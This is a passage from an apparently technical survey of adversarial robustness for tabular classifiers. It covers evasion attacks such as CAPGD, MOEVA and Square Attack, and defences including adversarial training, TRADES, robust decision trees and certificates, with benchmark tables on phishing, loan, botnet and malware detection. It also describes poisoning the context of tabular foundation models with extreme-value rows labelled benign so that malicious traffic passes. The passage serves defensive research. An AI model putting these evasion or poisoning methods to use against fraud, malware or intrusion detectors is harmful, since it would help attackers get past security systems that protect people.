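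The search starts with a population of identical copies of the original row, a good starting point because a real row already satisfies the rules. In each generation, the program picks random pairs of rows and swaps sections of their features to create new rows (crossover). It then randomly changes the features that the attacker controls (mutation) and selects the rows that survive into the next generation.

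The program selects rows by comparing them on all three quantities without adding them into one score. Suppose three altered loan applications obey every rule. The first has a default probability of 0.6 at a distance of 0.1, the second has 0.4 at 0.3, and the third has 0.7 at 0.2. The third has a higher probability and a greater distance than the first, so the program discards it first. Of the other two, the first has the smaller distance and the second has the lower probability, so the program can keep both and combine them later. Keeping varied rows helps the search get past places where a gradient attack would stop.

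MOEVA's drawback is the large number of trials it needs. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* runs it for 100 generations with 100 new rows in each, so it scores about 10,000 candidates for every row it attacks, whereas CAPGD takes 20 gradient steps.

### Using the cheap attack first

The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every row, then runs MOEVA on the rows that CAPGD failed to turn into valid evasions. Only CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows, and only MOEVA succeeded on 953. The graph search that Kireev and colleagues used succeeded on just five rows that both attacks missed. An earlier version of CAA, described in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* by Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), also included CPGD, which became redundant once CAPGD succeeded on every row that CPGD did.

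The main comparison used five types of neural network and four datasets: phishing links, Lending Club loans, botnet traffic and the survival of intensive-care patients. Each attack could change a row by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. The table gives results for two of the networks, TabNet and TabTransformer, which both use attention to weight some inputs more heavily than others. The figures are the percentage of the attacked class, such as phishing links or botnet traffic, that each network still classified correctly.

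| Dataset and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Seconds, MOEVA | Seconds, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 165 | 58 |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 75 | 17 |
| Loans, TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 68 | 23 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 124 | 83 |
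| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 157 | 182 |
| Botnets, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 98 | 110 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 77 | 25 |
| Intensive care, TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 65 | 49 |

CAA produced the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset. The exception was one network on the loan data, where the graph search reduced accuracy by 0.6 percentage points more but took more than three times as long. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, but slightly slower on the botnet data, where CAPGD never succeeded and only added to the running time.

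The botnet results also show that a short search can make a network look robust. Another of the five networks kept 94% of its botnet detections under CAA with MOEVA's usual 100 generations. Its robust accuracy fell below 40% with 200 generations and to zero with 1,000, but TabTransformer's detections survived the longer search.

### When to generate new attacks

The amount of computation an attack needs largely determines which form of training is practical. Ordinary training needs one gradient calculation per batch. Ten-step PGD adds ten more, so adversarial training from scratch takes roughly eleven times as much computation. This is usually manageable for a small network trained on tabular data.

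MOEVA is too slow to run throughout training on a large dataset. The Lending Club training set has about 915,000 loans, including around 183,000 in default. Attacking each defaulted loan once per epoch for 20 epochs would require scoring more than 36 billion candidate rows. Adversarial retraining with 1,000 of these loans requires scoring only 10 million, because the developer attacks a finished model once and reuses the results. Retraining is therefore the practical choice for slow searches like MOEVA, and for attacks that have to build and test real objects.

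Repeated retraining runs this cycle several times, attacking each new model in turn. This keeps the altered rows more relevant to the current model, but every round requires another full attack. Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a trained network and continues training for a few epochs, with fresh attacks on every batch. Two epochs of fine-tuning take about a tenth as much compute as 20 epochs of adversarial training, which makes fine-tuning attractive when an organization already has a network that took a lot of compute to train.

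One round of retraining is sometimes enough. When Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained their botnet network on MOEVA's output, the attack's success rate dropped from 100% to 0.8%. On the loan network, it dropped only from 97.48% to 85.20%. After retraining on the output of the weaker CPGD attack, MOEVA still succeeded 94.90% of the time. These tests were demanding because the attacker had four times the budget the defender had used in training. Retraining also slowed the attack on the loan network, so that MOEVA needed 100 generations to reach 84% success, compared with 12 before.

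### Early experiments with malware

Malware researchers tried retraining before the min-max objective became standard. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) represented each Android app as a row of 545,333 yes-or-no features. Their attack could add up to 20 features through the app's manifest, a file that lists its components and permissions. It never removed any, so that the malware would keep working.

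In one experiment, a finished network was trained for one more epoch on a mix of harmless apps and 20, 100 or 250 malware rows altered to evade it. When malware made up 30% of each training batch, 100 altered rows reduced the evasion rate from 73% to 67%. With 250, the rate rose to as much as 79%, worse than with no retraining. When malware made up half of each batch, only the largest set helped, lowering the rate from 69% to 68%.

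Grosse and colleagues concluded that too many altered rows can weaken a network. They may be right, but these differences are small for an experiment of this kind. Elsewhere in the same paper, a network with the same layers and the same 30% share of malware has an evasion rate of 63%, not 73%. If two such networks can differ by ten points before any retraining, a change of six points may not mean much. Grosse and colleagues also noted that they had tried only one round and that ideally they would keep attacking each new network.

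Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, did use the full min-max loop. Because their features were also yes-or-no values, they took several gradient steps and then rounded the result to 0 or 1. On a small dataset of app permissions, this training reduced the success rate of the same attack from 100% to 7.8%. Two attacks that only removed features still succeeded every time, although removing a permission without breaking the malware takes more work than adding one.

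### Trading clean loss against stability

The min-max objective looks only at attacked rows and contains no setting for how much clean accuracy the defender is willing to lose. TRADES, a method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, adds one. Its objective is:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β × max over δ in S of D(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ]

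Here, f(x) is the set of class probabilities the network gives for row x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered row. In the second term, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The attack now searches for the permitted change that shifts the network's prediction the most, whether or not the original prediction was right.

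The parameter β sets how heavily TRADES penalizes predictions that change under attack (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ). When β is zero, TRADES is ordinary training. As β grows, the network's predictions become more stable but less accurate on unaltered rows. A network that gave every row the same probability would be perfectly stable, and only the first term of the loss keeps training from producing one.

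On the payment from the earlier example, Models A and B have the same clean loss of 0.513. The thief's best change produces a divergence of 0.031 for Model A and 0.008 for Model B. With β = 1, the total losses are close, at 0.544 for Model A and 0.521 for Model B. With β = 6, they are 0.697 and 0.559, so training favors Model B much more strongly.

The stability term does not use the true class, so a lender could also apply it to recent loans whose outcome nobody knows yet. But the term does not solve the problem of honest changes. If S includes cutting a loan from $10,000 to $8,430, TRADES still pushes the network to give both applications the same probability of default.

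### A 2026 variant for intrusion detection

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) adds a different stability term and several other terms to the loss. Its method, LARAR, aims to find the layers of a neural network that react most to an attack and protect them more strongly. The paper tests LARAR on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic records, using a neural network with two hidden layers.

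For each batch, PGD creates altered rows within a budget that grows from 0.015 in the first epoch to 0.3 in the last. The program then adds up five terms:

- the average of the loss on clean rows and the loss on attacked rows;
- the loss of a small extra classifier attached to each hidden layer;
- a penalty for differences between the gradients on clean and attacked rows;
- a penalty for how far the attack moves the output of the last hidden layer;
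- a weighted penalty for each layer's vulnerability score, which is the size of the change in the layer's output divided by the size of the original output.

LARAR classified 33.2% of records correctly under the PGD attack, compared with 28.7% for an earlier adversarial training method and 8.9% for an undefended network. Accuracy on unaltered records was 95.0%. The improvement under attack is modest, since random guessing between the two classes would get 50% right.

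The layer weights, which are the main new idea, do not seem to work as intended. The program adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the total loss. Vulnerability scores are never negative, so the easiest way to do this is to keep lowering the weights. Both fell from 1 to about −19. A negative weight turns the penalty into a reward for reacting strongly to attacks. Nasir and colleagues interpret the slightly lower weight on the first layer as stronger protection for the more vulnerable layer, but the negative sign implies the opposite. The scores did fall during training, probably because of the other terms in the loss.

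The attack also appears weak. Ten PGD steps of 0.01 can move a feature by only 0.1 from its random starting point, although the budget is 0.3. A feature therefore has only a one-in-six chance of starting close enough to reach the more damaging edge of the budget. FGSM uses the whole budget in one step and reduced LARAR's accuracy to 31.5%, lower than PGD did. A well-tuned PGD attack should do at least as much damage as a single step, so the true worst-case accuracy is probably lower than either figure.

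### Adding synthetic rows

Synthetic-data augmentation addresses a different problem, a shortage of examples. Only 0.7% of the rows in the botnet dataset come from infected machines, so a network has few examples from which to learn the boundary between botnet and normal traffic. Chernikova and Oprea found that networks trained on more imbalanced data were easier to evade.

The developer trains a generator on the real rows, draws new rows of a chosen class from it and adds them to the training data. A common choice is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network generates rows, a second classifies rows as real or generated, and the two are trained against each other. The developer can then run the usual training loop on the enlarged dataset, attacking both real and synthetic rows. *Tabular Bench* includes augmented training with and without adversarial training, and *Boundary-Seeking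 GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) pairs a GAN with a TabTransformer.

Synthetic rows need the same validity checks as attacked ones, because a generator can also produce rows that break the rules between features. The labels can also be wrong, because a row generated as "fraud" may look like a legitimate payment. A generator that imitates past fraud mostly produces rows that fall between known cases. It does not search for the changes that would fool the current network, so augmentation supplements the attack in the training loop but does not replace it.

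A GAN can also generate attacked rows if it is trained for evasion. MalGAN, one of the attacks that Podschwadt and Takabi tested, trains a generator to add features to malware until a detector classifies it as benign. It evaded the undefended network with 77% of the malware in the small permissions dataset. On the larger collection of Android apps, it changed an average of 227 features per app, but none of the apps evaded the detector.

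## Hardening tree ensembles and pretrained tabular models

Gradient attacks such as PGD need a score that changes gradually as the row changes, and tree ensembles, still a standard choice for tabular data, don't have one. A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each step and ends at a leaf that holds a score. A random forest averages the scores of many trees. Boosting, used by the popular programs XGBoost and LightGBM, fits trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their scores. In all of these models, the score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't use it to choose how to change the row.

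A tree ensemble can resist an attack that estimates gradients and still fail against random search. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked XGBoost on a phishing dataset, changing each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations and averaging the model's accuracy over budgets from zero to that limit. ZOO, which estimates the gradient by making small changes to features and observing the score, left average accuracy at 98.0%, compared with 98.1% on clean data. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, reduced it to 36.2%. More queries did not help ZOO, because most small changes leave a row in the same leaf and return the same score. A defender who had tested only with ZOO would therefore have thought the model almost immune. The attacks ignored the rules between features, however, so some of the altered rows may match no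 real page.

### Exact attacks and adversarial boosting

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the smallest change that makes a tree ensemble misclassify a row. They write the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold has a 0-or-1 variable for whether the feature is below it, and each leaf has a variable for whether the row ends there. Constraints keep the threshold variables consistent (an amount below 300 is also below 500), allow one active leaf per tree and require the total score to give the wrong class. A solver then minimizes the distance from the original row. If it finishes, no smaller evasion exists under that distance. The problem is NP-hard, so the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the ensemble. Their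 faster attack repeatedly changes the single feature that moves the score most, until the class flips.

They used the fast attack for a defence called adversarial boosting. Before fitting each new tree, the program attacks every training row against the current ensemble, adds the altered rows with their correct labels and fits the tree to both sets. In their experiment, which separated handwritten 2s from 6s, the attack could alter up to 28 of each image's 784 pixels. After 1,000 rounds, the model had trained on more than 11 million altered images. Its error on unaltered images was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary model, but it needed deeper trees. It was harder to evade by changing a few pixels than any other model they tested, but easier to evade than the ordinary model when changes were measured by L1, L2 or L∞ distance.

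Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest that the weakness arises because boosting never revises the trees it has already built, whereas a neural network updates all its weights on every new attack. The first few trees are fitted before the later attacks exist, so they may remain the model's weak point.

### Scoring a split by its worst case

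Chen and colleagues therefore build robustness into every split, starting with the first tree. In an invented example, five legitimate payments are for 100, 140, 180, 220 and 480 euros, and five fraudulent ones are for 520, 530, 540, 700 and 900 euros. A tree has to pick one threshold and treat every payment above it as fraud.

An ordinary tree picks the threshold with the lowest Gini impurity. The impurity of one side of the split is the chance that two payments drawn from it at random, with replacement, belong to different classes. The threshold's impurity is the average of the two sides, weighted by the number of payments in each. A threshold of 500 euros separates the classes perfectly, but if anyone can shift an amount by up to 50 euros, four payments are close enough to cross it.

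| Threshold | Errors, unaltered | Impurity, unaltered | Payments that can cross | Errors, worst case | Impurity, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 euros | 0 | 0 | 480, 520, 530, 540 | 4 | 0.476 |
| 350 euros | 1 | 0.167 | none | 1 | 0.167 |

The robust tree compares the last column and picks 350 euros. The price is that it blocks the honest payment of 480 euros.

Finding the worst case takes much more computation when many points lie near a threshold. Four points can fall on the two sides in 16 ways and 20 points in more than a million, and the program has to score every candidate threshold of every feature. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four arrangements: no points move, all points near the threshold go left, all go right, or all switch sides. In the example, switching sides gives the true worst case of 0.476, but in general the four arrangements only approximate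 the worst case.

On all 11 datasets used to test boosted trees, the robust version took larger changes to fool. The effect on accuracy varied a lot. On a diabetes dataset, with features scaled from 0 to 1, the smallest change that fooled the model grew from 0.047 to 0.114 on average, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.6%. On a dataset of RNA sequences, the average smallest change grew only from 0.034 to 0.054, and clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

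The example also allows an honest customer to move a payment from 480 euros to above 500, but no customer would do this in order to be blocked. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduces GROOT, an algorithm that lets the developer specify that only the malicious class moves. The worst-case impurity of the split at 500 euros then drops to 0.375, but 350 euros is still the better split. The developer can also set a separate limit for each feature and direction, for example so that a feature can rise freely but not fall. A defender who expects only some attackers to adapt can use the setting ρ to specify the share of malicious rows that can move.

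GROOT replaces the search over arrangements with a formula for how many points the attacker should move. The formula takes the same time to compute however many points are near the threshold. Vos and Verwer report that GROOT trains about a hundred times faster than TREANT, an earlier method in which the developer writes attack rules with costs and a solver optimizes each split against them.

### A smooth version of the worst case

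The min-max objective can also work for boosted trees without a change to the splitting rule. *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei, 2019) uses the fact that a tree's thresholds come from values in the training data. Altered rows that lie between the same thresholds always reach the same leaves, so one row can represent each group, which reduces an infinite set of possible changes to a finite list.

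Boosting needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score, which exists even though the gradient with respect to the row is useless. The maximum loss over the list is not smooth, so the method replaces it with the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the losses. For losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3, this gives 3.11, close to the true maximum of 3. The method then fits each new tree to reduce this smoothed worst-case loss.

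They tested the method on census records, predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. In their scenario, people who earn less try to qualify for a loan by claiming up to eight extra working hours a week, up to $2,500 in extra capital gains and a few other false details. The table shows results against the strongest attacker. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and recall stays the same under attack because high earners have no reason to lie.

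| Training | Recall | Precision, no attack | Precision, attack | F1, no attack | F1, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 63.5% | 76.3% | 62.5% | 0.693 | 0.630 |
| Adversarial boosting | 50.5% | 84.2% | 82.2% | 0.631 | 0.626 |
| Adversarial training | 66.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% | 0.710 | 0.658 |

Calzavara and colleagues prefer their own method because it has the best F1 in both settings. Under attack, about 35 of every 100 people their model approves earn too little, compared with 18 for adversarial boosting. The extra rows in adversarial boosting all belong to the low-income class, which pushes the model towards predicting that class. As a result, it also turns away half of the people who qualify. A lender could still prefer it if a bad loan costs much more than a lost customer.

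### What a certificate adds

An attack can only show that a row is vulnerable. When it fails, a stronger attack might still succeed, as Square Attack did where ZOO had failed. A certificate proves that no change within the budget alters the predicted class.

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives a quick certificate for boosted trees. The method finds the worst leaf the attacker can reach in each tree and adds up the scores of those leaves. If the total gives the right class, the row is safe. If not, the row may still be safe, because reaching the worst leaf in every tree may require contradictory changes.

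Suppose a thief can change a fraudulent payment of 550 euros by up to 100 euros either way, and the bank blocks any payment with a total score above zero. One tree gives +1 above 500 euros and −1 below. Another gives +1.5 below 600 euros and −0.5 above. The payment scores 2.5, but the lowest leaves of the two trees add up to −1.5, so the program cannot certify it. No amount is both below 500 and above 600 euros, so the lowest score the thief can reach is 0.5, and the bank still blocks the payment.

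The trees in this example are stumps, with one split each. For stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein can calculate the exact worst case by grouping all the splits on the same feature and checking each interval between thresholds. Deeper trees split on several features, so the features can't be checked separately, and only the cautious bound is quick to compute. Andriushchenko and Hein also train on the bound, choosing each new tree to reduce the guaranteed worst-case loss.

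Restricting the ensemble can also make exact checking easy. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced "large-spread" ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the attacker's budget apart. A permitted change to one feature can then cross thresholds in only one tree, which rules out conflicts like the one between 500 and 600 euros. The restriction reduced accuracy slightly, but the models were usually more robust than ordinary ensembles.

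That work covered ensembles in which the trees vote. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended it to boosting. Under the L∞ distance, each feature has its own budget, so the program can find the worst leaf of each tree separately and add up the results exactly. Under L1 or L2, the trees share one budget and the problem is NP-hard again, although the paper's algorithm was fast in practice.

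### Robust trees compared in 2025 and 2026

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared eight ways of training tree ensembles on six datasets. They used an exact solver to count the rows whose predictions no permitted change could flip. They set the size of the permitted change for each dataset, aiming to flip about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions. The table shows results for six of the methods on card-fraud data and German credit records.

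| Method | Fraud, clean | Fraud, attacked | Fraud, training time | Credit, clean | Credit, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s | 73% | 70% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s | 69% | 66% |
| GROOT forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s | 70% | 69% |
| Forest with Chen and colleagues' splits | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s | 74% | 71% |
| Boosted trees with Chen and colleagues' splits | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s | 73% | 70% |
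| Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted stumps | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s | 73% | 72% |

On the fraud data, GROOT's robust splitting raised the forest's accuracy under attack from 10% to 76% without lowering its clean accuracy, and training took about two seconds longer. On the credit records there was little to gain, because the ordinary forest lost only three points under attack.

The fraud figures need some caution. The permitted change was only 0.00015, so they show that ordinary trees put thresholds extremely close to real payments, but not that robust trees would still catch a thief who spends 400 euros less. The ordinary forest also lost far more of its correct predictions than the intended tenth. A model that called every payment legitimate would have the same accuracy with and without an attack, as the boosted stumps do here. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their ordinary boosted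 models gained robustness by leaning towards the majority class. They report accuracy but not recall, so the table doesn't show how much fraud each model catches.

The two robust forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Boosted ensembles were generally quicker to verify. Verification time matters because a developer who tunes the settings for robustness has to verify every candidate model.

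Retraining on the output of a search attack is simpler because it works with any standard tree-training software. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked training rows with Square Attack, added altered copies equal in number to a quarter of the training set, and retrained the models. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy under the same attack rose from 37.2% to 75.5%, while its clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. On network traffic, a random forest improved from 18.4% to 34.0%, but it classified only 7% of rows correctly at the largest attack budget.

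The phishing forest got slightly worse, falling from 76.9% to 72.0%. Rajhans and Khawarev think the altered rows were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust. Chance may also have contributed, because they attacked only 300 rows in a single run. Elsewhere in the paper, the untreated forest scores 79.3% under the same attack, more than two points above the 76.9% reported here.

### Models that read labelled rows as context

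The best-known tabular foundation models are TabPFN and TabICL. Such models can classify data from a new task without any change to their weights. A developer first trains a large transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on huge numbers of synthetic tables. A bank can then give the model several thousand of its own labelled payments as context, together with a new payment, and the model outputs a probability for each class. Unlike trees, these models have gradients that an attacker can use.

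In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL with CAA, which combines gradient steps with genetic search and keeps the altered inputs within the constraints between features. They tested the models on the Lending Club loans, phishing links and intensive-care records, and gave the attacker a budget of 0.5 and full access to the model and its context. TabPFNv2's recall on the attacked class fell from 59.7% to 9.0% on the loans and from 97.1% to 25.2% on the phishing links. XGBoost did about as badly, with recall of 10.3% and 16.3% under attack.

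Foundation models can also help an attacker. Someone with labelled rows for the target model's task can load them into TabPFNv2, craft inputs that fool it and send those inputs to the target. Loan records altered using only TabPFNv2 cut XGBoost's recall from 67.9% to 32.7%.

Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. The first, adversarial fine-tuning, updates the weights on attacked rows in the usual way. The second leaves the weights alone and changes the context:

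1. Divide the labelled context rows into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part, using the other four as the context.
3. Put the altered rows, with their true labels, into the context in place of the originals.
4. Do the same for the other parts, then divide the rows again and repeat, for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts from the original row, so the changes never build up beyond the defence budget of 0.3. The final context contains examples of evasive loan applications or phishing links with their correct labels. The table gives recall on the attacked class. Both defences use CAA to generate their altered rows.

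| Dataset and model | No attack, no defence | CAA, no defence | CAA, weights changed | CAA, context changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| Loans, TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| Phishing, TabICL | 96.7% | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| Intensive care, TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
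| Intensive care, TabICL | 75.5% | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

Changing the context helped far more than changing the weights. Precision on ordinary data hardly changed, with the largest drop being from 32.2% to 29.4%, for TabICL on the intensive-care records. It would have fallen more if the models had raised their recall just by predicting the attacked class more often.

How well the defence works depends heavily on the attack that generates the altered rows. Djilani and colleagues built the context with CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA. TabPFNv2 then caught 94.7% of phishing links attacked with CAPGD but only 25.9% of those attacked with CAA, almost the same as with no defence. Fine-tuning the weights with CAPGD did slightly better against CAA, at 31.8%.

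Conventional networks with adversarial training could still be more robust. A TabTransformer kept a recall of 69.9% on the attacked loans, well above either foundation model. But training was less dependable across networks. On the same data, TabNet had a recall of zero after training, even without an attack.

### Tampering with the context

Djilani and colleagues assumed that nobody tampers with the context, but Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone does in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. They gave TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL 2,000 labelled records of network traffic and poisoned some of them. In the most effective attack, they set a few features to an extreme value, ten standard deviations above the mean, and labelled those rows benign. When malicious traffic carried the same extreme values, ten such rows were enough to make TabPFN-2.5 classify 95.9% of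 it as benign on one dataset, and TabICL 99.7%. Clean accuracy stayed close to 100% even with many more poisoned rows, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the attack.

Simply giving malicious rows the wrong label was much less effective. With a fifth of the context poisoned like this, TabPFN-2.5 still classified 98.9% of ordinary test rows correctly and TabICL 88.2%. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context had no consistent effect, at least with the one selection strategy that Nassiri and colleagues tried. The extreme-value attack did not affect XGBoost, but only because its training rows were clean, so the comparison does not show how well XGBoost would perform with a poisoned training set.

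They also tested evasion with clean context. They trained a small neural network to imitate each model's probabilities, ran a PGD-style attack on the imitation and sent the altered rows to the real model. This lets an attacker use gradients even against XGBoost. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size.

On traffic from household devices, the attack changed more predictions than noise did, by up to 54 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5 and up to 52 for XGBoost. TabICL's results on the other dataset show why the comparison with noise matters. The difference was 35 points at the smallest budget but less than one point at the largest, because noise alone changed almost as many predictions as the attack.

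Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every feature they had kept in the data. They did not require packet counts to stay consistent with byte totals, and they let the attack alter values that the other side of a connection controls. Their evasion rates therefore measure how sensitive the models are to altered numbers, and an attacker who has to send working traffic may evade detection much less often.

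## How much robustness is gained and how much clean accuracy is lost

Adversarial training can make a classifier much harder to evade, but it can also make it worse at classifying rows that nobody has altered. For *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues measured both effects on more than 200 neural networks. They used five tasks:

| Task | Rows | Features | Rules between features | Attacked class | Its share of the rows |
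|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | phishing | 50% |
| Lending Club loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | loans that default | 20% |
| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | botnet traffic | 0.7% |
| Intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | patients who die | 8.6% |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | malware | about half |

They trained five types of network on each task: TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME. RLN learns how strongly to penalize each of its weights, which leaves many of them close to zero. STG uses random gates during training to select features, and VIME learns to fill in hidden values before it learns the classes.

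The attacker was again CAA, with an L2 budget of 0.5, and it attacked only one class per task, such as phishing links. On the phishing task, robust accuracy is therefore the share of phishing links that the network still catches under attack. The main clean accuracy figure covers the same class, so it is recall. A network that flagged every link would score 100% on both. Added errors on legitimate rows show up only in the appendix, which gives accuracy, precision and AUC for the full test set.

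### Five networks on the same phishing links

The table combines the two sets of results for phishing. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training first, then for adversarial training. The false positive rates can be calculated from recall and overall accuracy because half of the links are legitimate.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Overall accuracy | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
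| TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 94.0% → 93.1% | 5.7% → 7.9% | 0.981 → 0.974 |
| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 94.5% → 93.3% | 5.6% → 8.7% | 0.984 → 0.977 |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 92.8% → 92.5% | 7.1% → 8.4% | 0.974 → 0.973 |
| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 92.0% → 86.2% | 9.4% → 21.9% | 0.973 → 0.949 |
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 94.6% → 70.0% | 4.5% → 59.4% | 0.986 → 0.947 |

Adversarial training raised the share of attacked links that TabTransformer catches from about one in eleven to more than half, and lowered its overall accuracy by less than a percentage point. The model also blocks 22 more of every 1,000 legitimate links than it did before. STG and TabNet have the highest robust accuracy, but after adversarial training STG blocks more than a fifth of legitimate links and TabNet blocks most of them.

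Recall on unaltered phishing links, the benchmark's main measure of clean performance, rose slightly or moderately for all five networks, so by that measure the training appears to do no harm. TabNet's recall rose the most, from 93.7% to 99.4%, because it flagged most links as phishing and so missed few that were.

Part of TabNet's problem is its threshold. Its AUC of 0.947 means that it still ranks phishing links well above legitimate ones, but it classifies most links of both kinds as phishing. Raising the threshold would restore much of the accuracy but let more attacked links through. Similarly, lowering the threshold of an ordinary TabNet until it blocked 59% of legitimate links would probably catch more attacked links without any adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues do not compare networks at equal false positive rates, so it is unclear how much of the 91.8% comes from resistance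 to the attack and how much from flagging more links.

The choice of attack can reverse the measured effect of adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues also ran an attack that ignores the rules between features, and counted any invalid row as a failed attack. By that test, RLN's robust accuracy fell from 90.1% to 56.6% after adversarial training. Under the attack that respects the rules, it rose from 10.8% to 56.2%. A developer who used only the first test would wrongly conclude that adversarial training had made the model less robust.

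Silva and colleagues note that no universal measure of robustness exists. Their AURORA tool includes attack deterioration, the relative drop in performance between unaltered and attacked rows. A classifier that flags everything has zero deterioration and zero changed predictions. Such measures, like robust accuracy, therefore need to be reported with clean accuracy.

### Loans, botnets and intensive care

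Adversarial training barely reduced clean accuracy in some of the other cases and made the classifier unusable in others. All figures in the table are percentages, again with ordinary training first.

| Task and network | Robust accuracy | Recall, no attack | Precision, no attack | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnets, VIME | 40.8 → 94.0 | 95.1 → 95.1 | 99.7 → 99.7 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
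| Botnets, TabNet | 0.0 → 0.2 | 96.1 → 0.2 | 95.8 → 50.0 | 99.9 → 99.3 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 7.9 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 73.8 | 31.4 → 29.3 | 63.3 → 59.0 |
| Loans, RLN | 0.0 → 63.0 | 68.5 → 69.3 | 31.8 → 30.9 | 64.1 → 62.8 |
| Loans, STG | 53.6 → 12.1 | 66.0 → 17.2 | 31.7 → 43.2 | 64.6 → 78.8 |
| Loans, TabNet | 0.4 → 0.0 | 66.8 → 0.0 | 32.6 → no alarms | 65.6 → 79.9 |
| Intensive care, TabTransformer | 45.9 → 65.1 | 75.5 → 77.2 | 28.7 → 27.2 | 81.0 → 79.4 |
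| Intensive care, TabNet | 5.3 → 58.4 | 79.6 → 98.4 | 25.9 → 9.0 | 77.7 → 10.4 |

Adversarial training succeeded with the least loss of clean accuracy for VIME on botnet traffic. The model's robust accuracy more than doubled. Both before and after the training, it caught about 387 of the 407 botnet rows in the test set and raised about one false alarm.

On the loan data, adversarial training made TabTransformer much more robust but noticeably more likely to refuse borrowers who repay. The precision and recall figures imply that it would refuse about 45% of these borrowers, compared with about 38% after ordinary training.

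After adversarial training on the loan data, TabNet predicts that practically every borrower will repay. Its accuracy still rises by 14 points, because about 80% of borrowers do repay. A lender who checked only accuracy would mistake this failure for an improvement. The AUC falls from 0.722 to 0.656, but the network still ranks borrowers better than chance, and a lower threshold for predicting default would catch some of the borrowers who default.

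The benchmark has 20 combinations of task and network, excluding malware. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by at least 19 points in ten of them, and seven of those ten lost less than five points of overall accuracy. The other three, STG and TabNet on phishing and TabNet on intensive care, lost five points or more.

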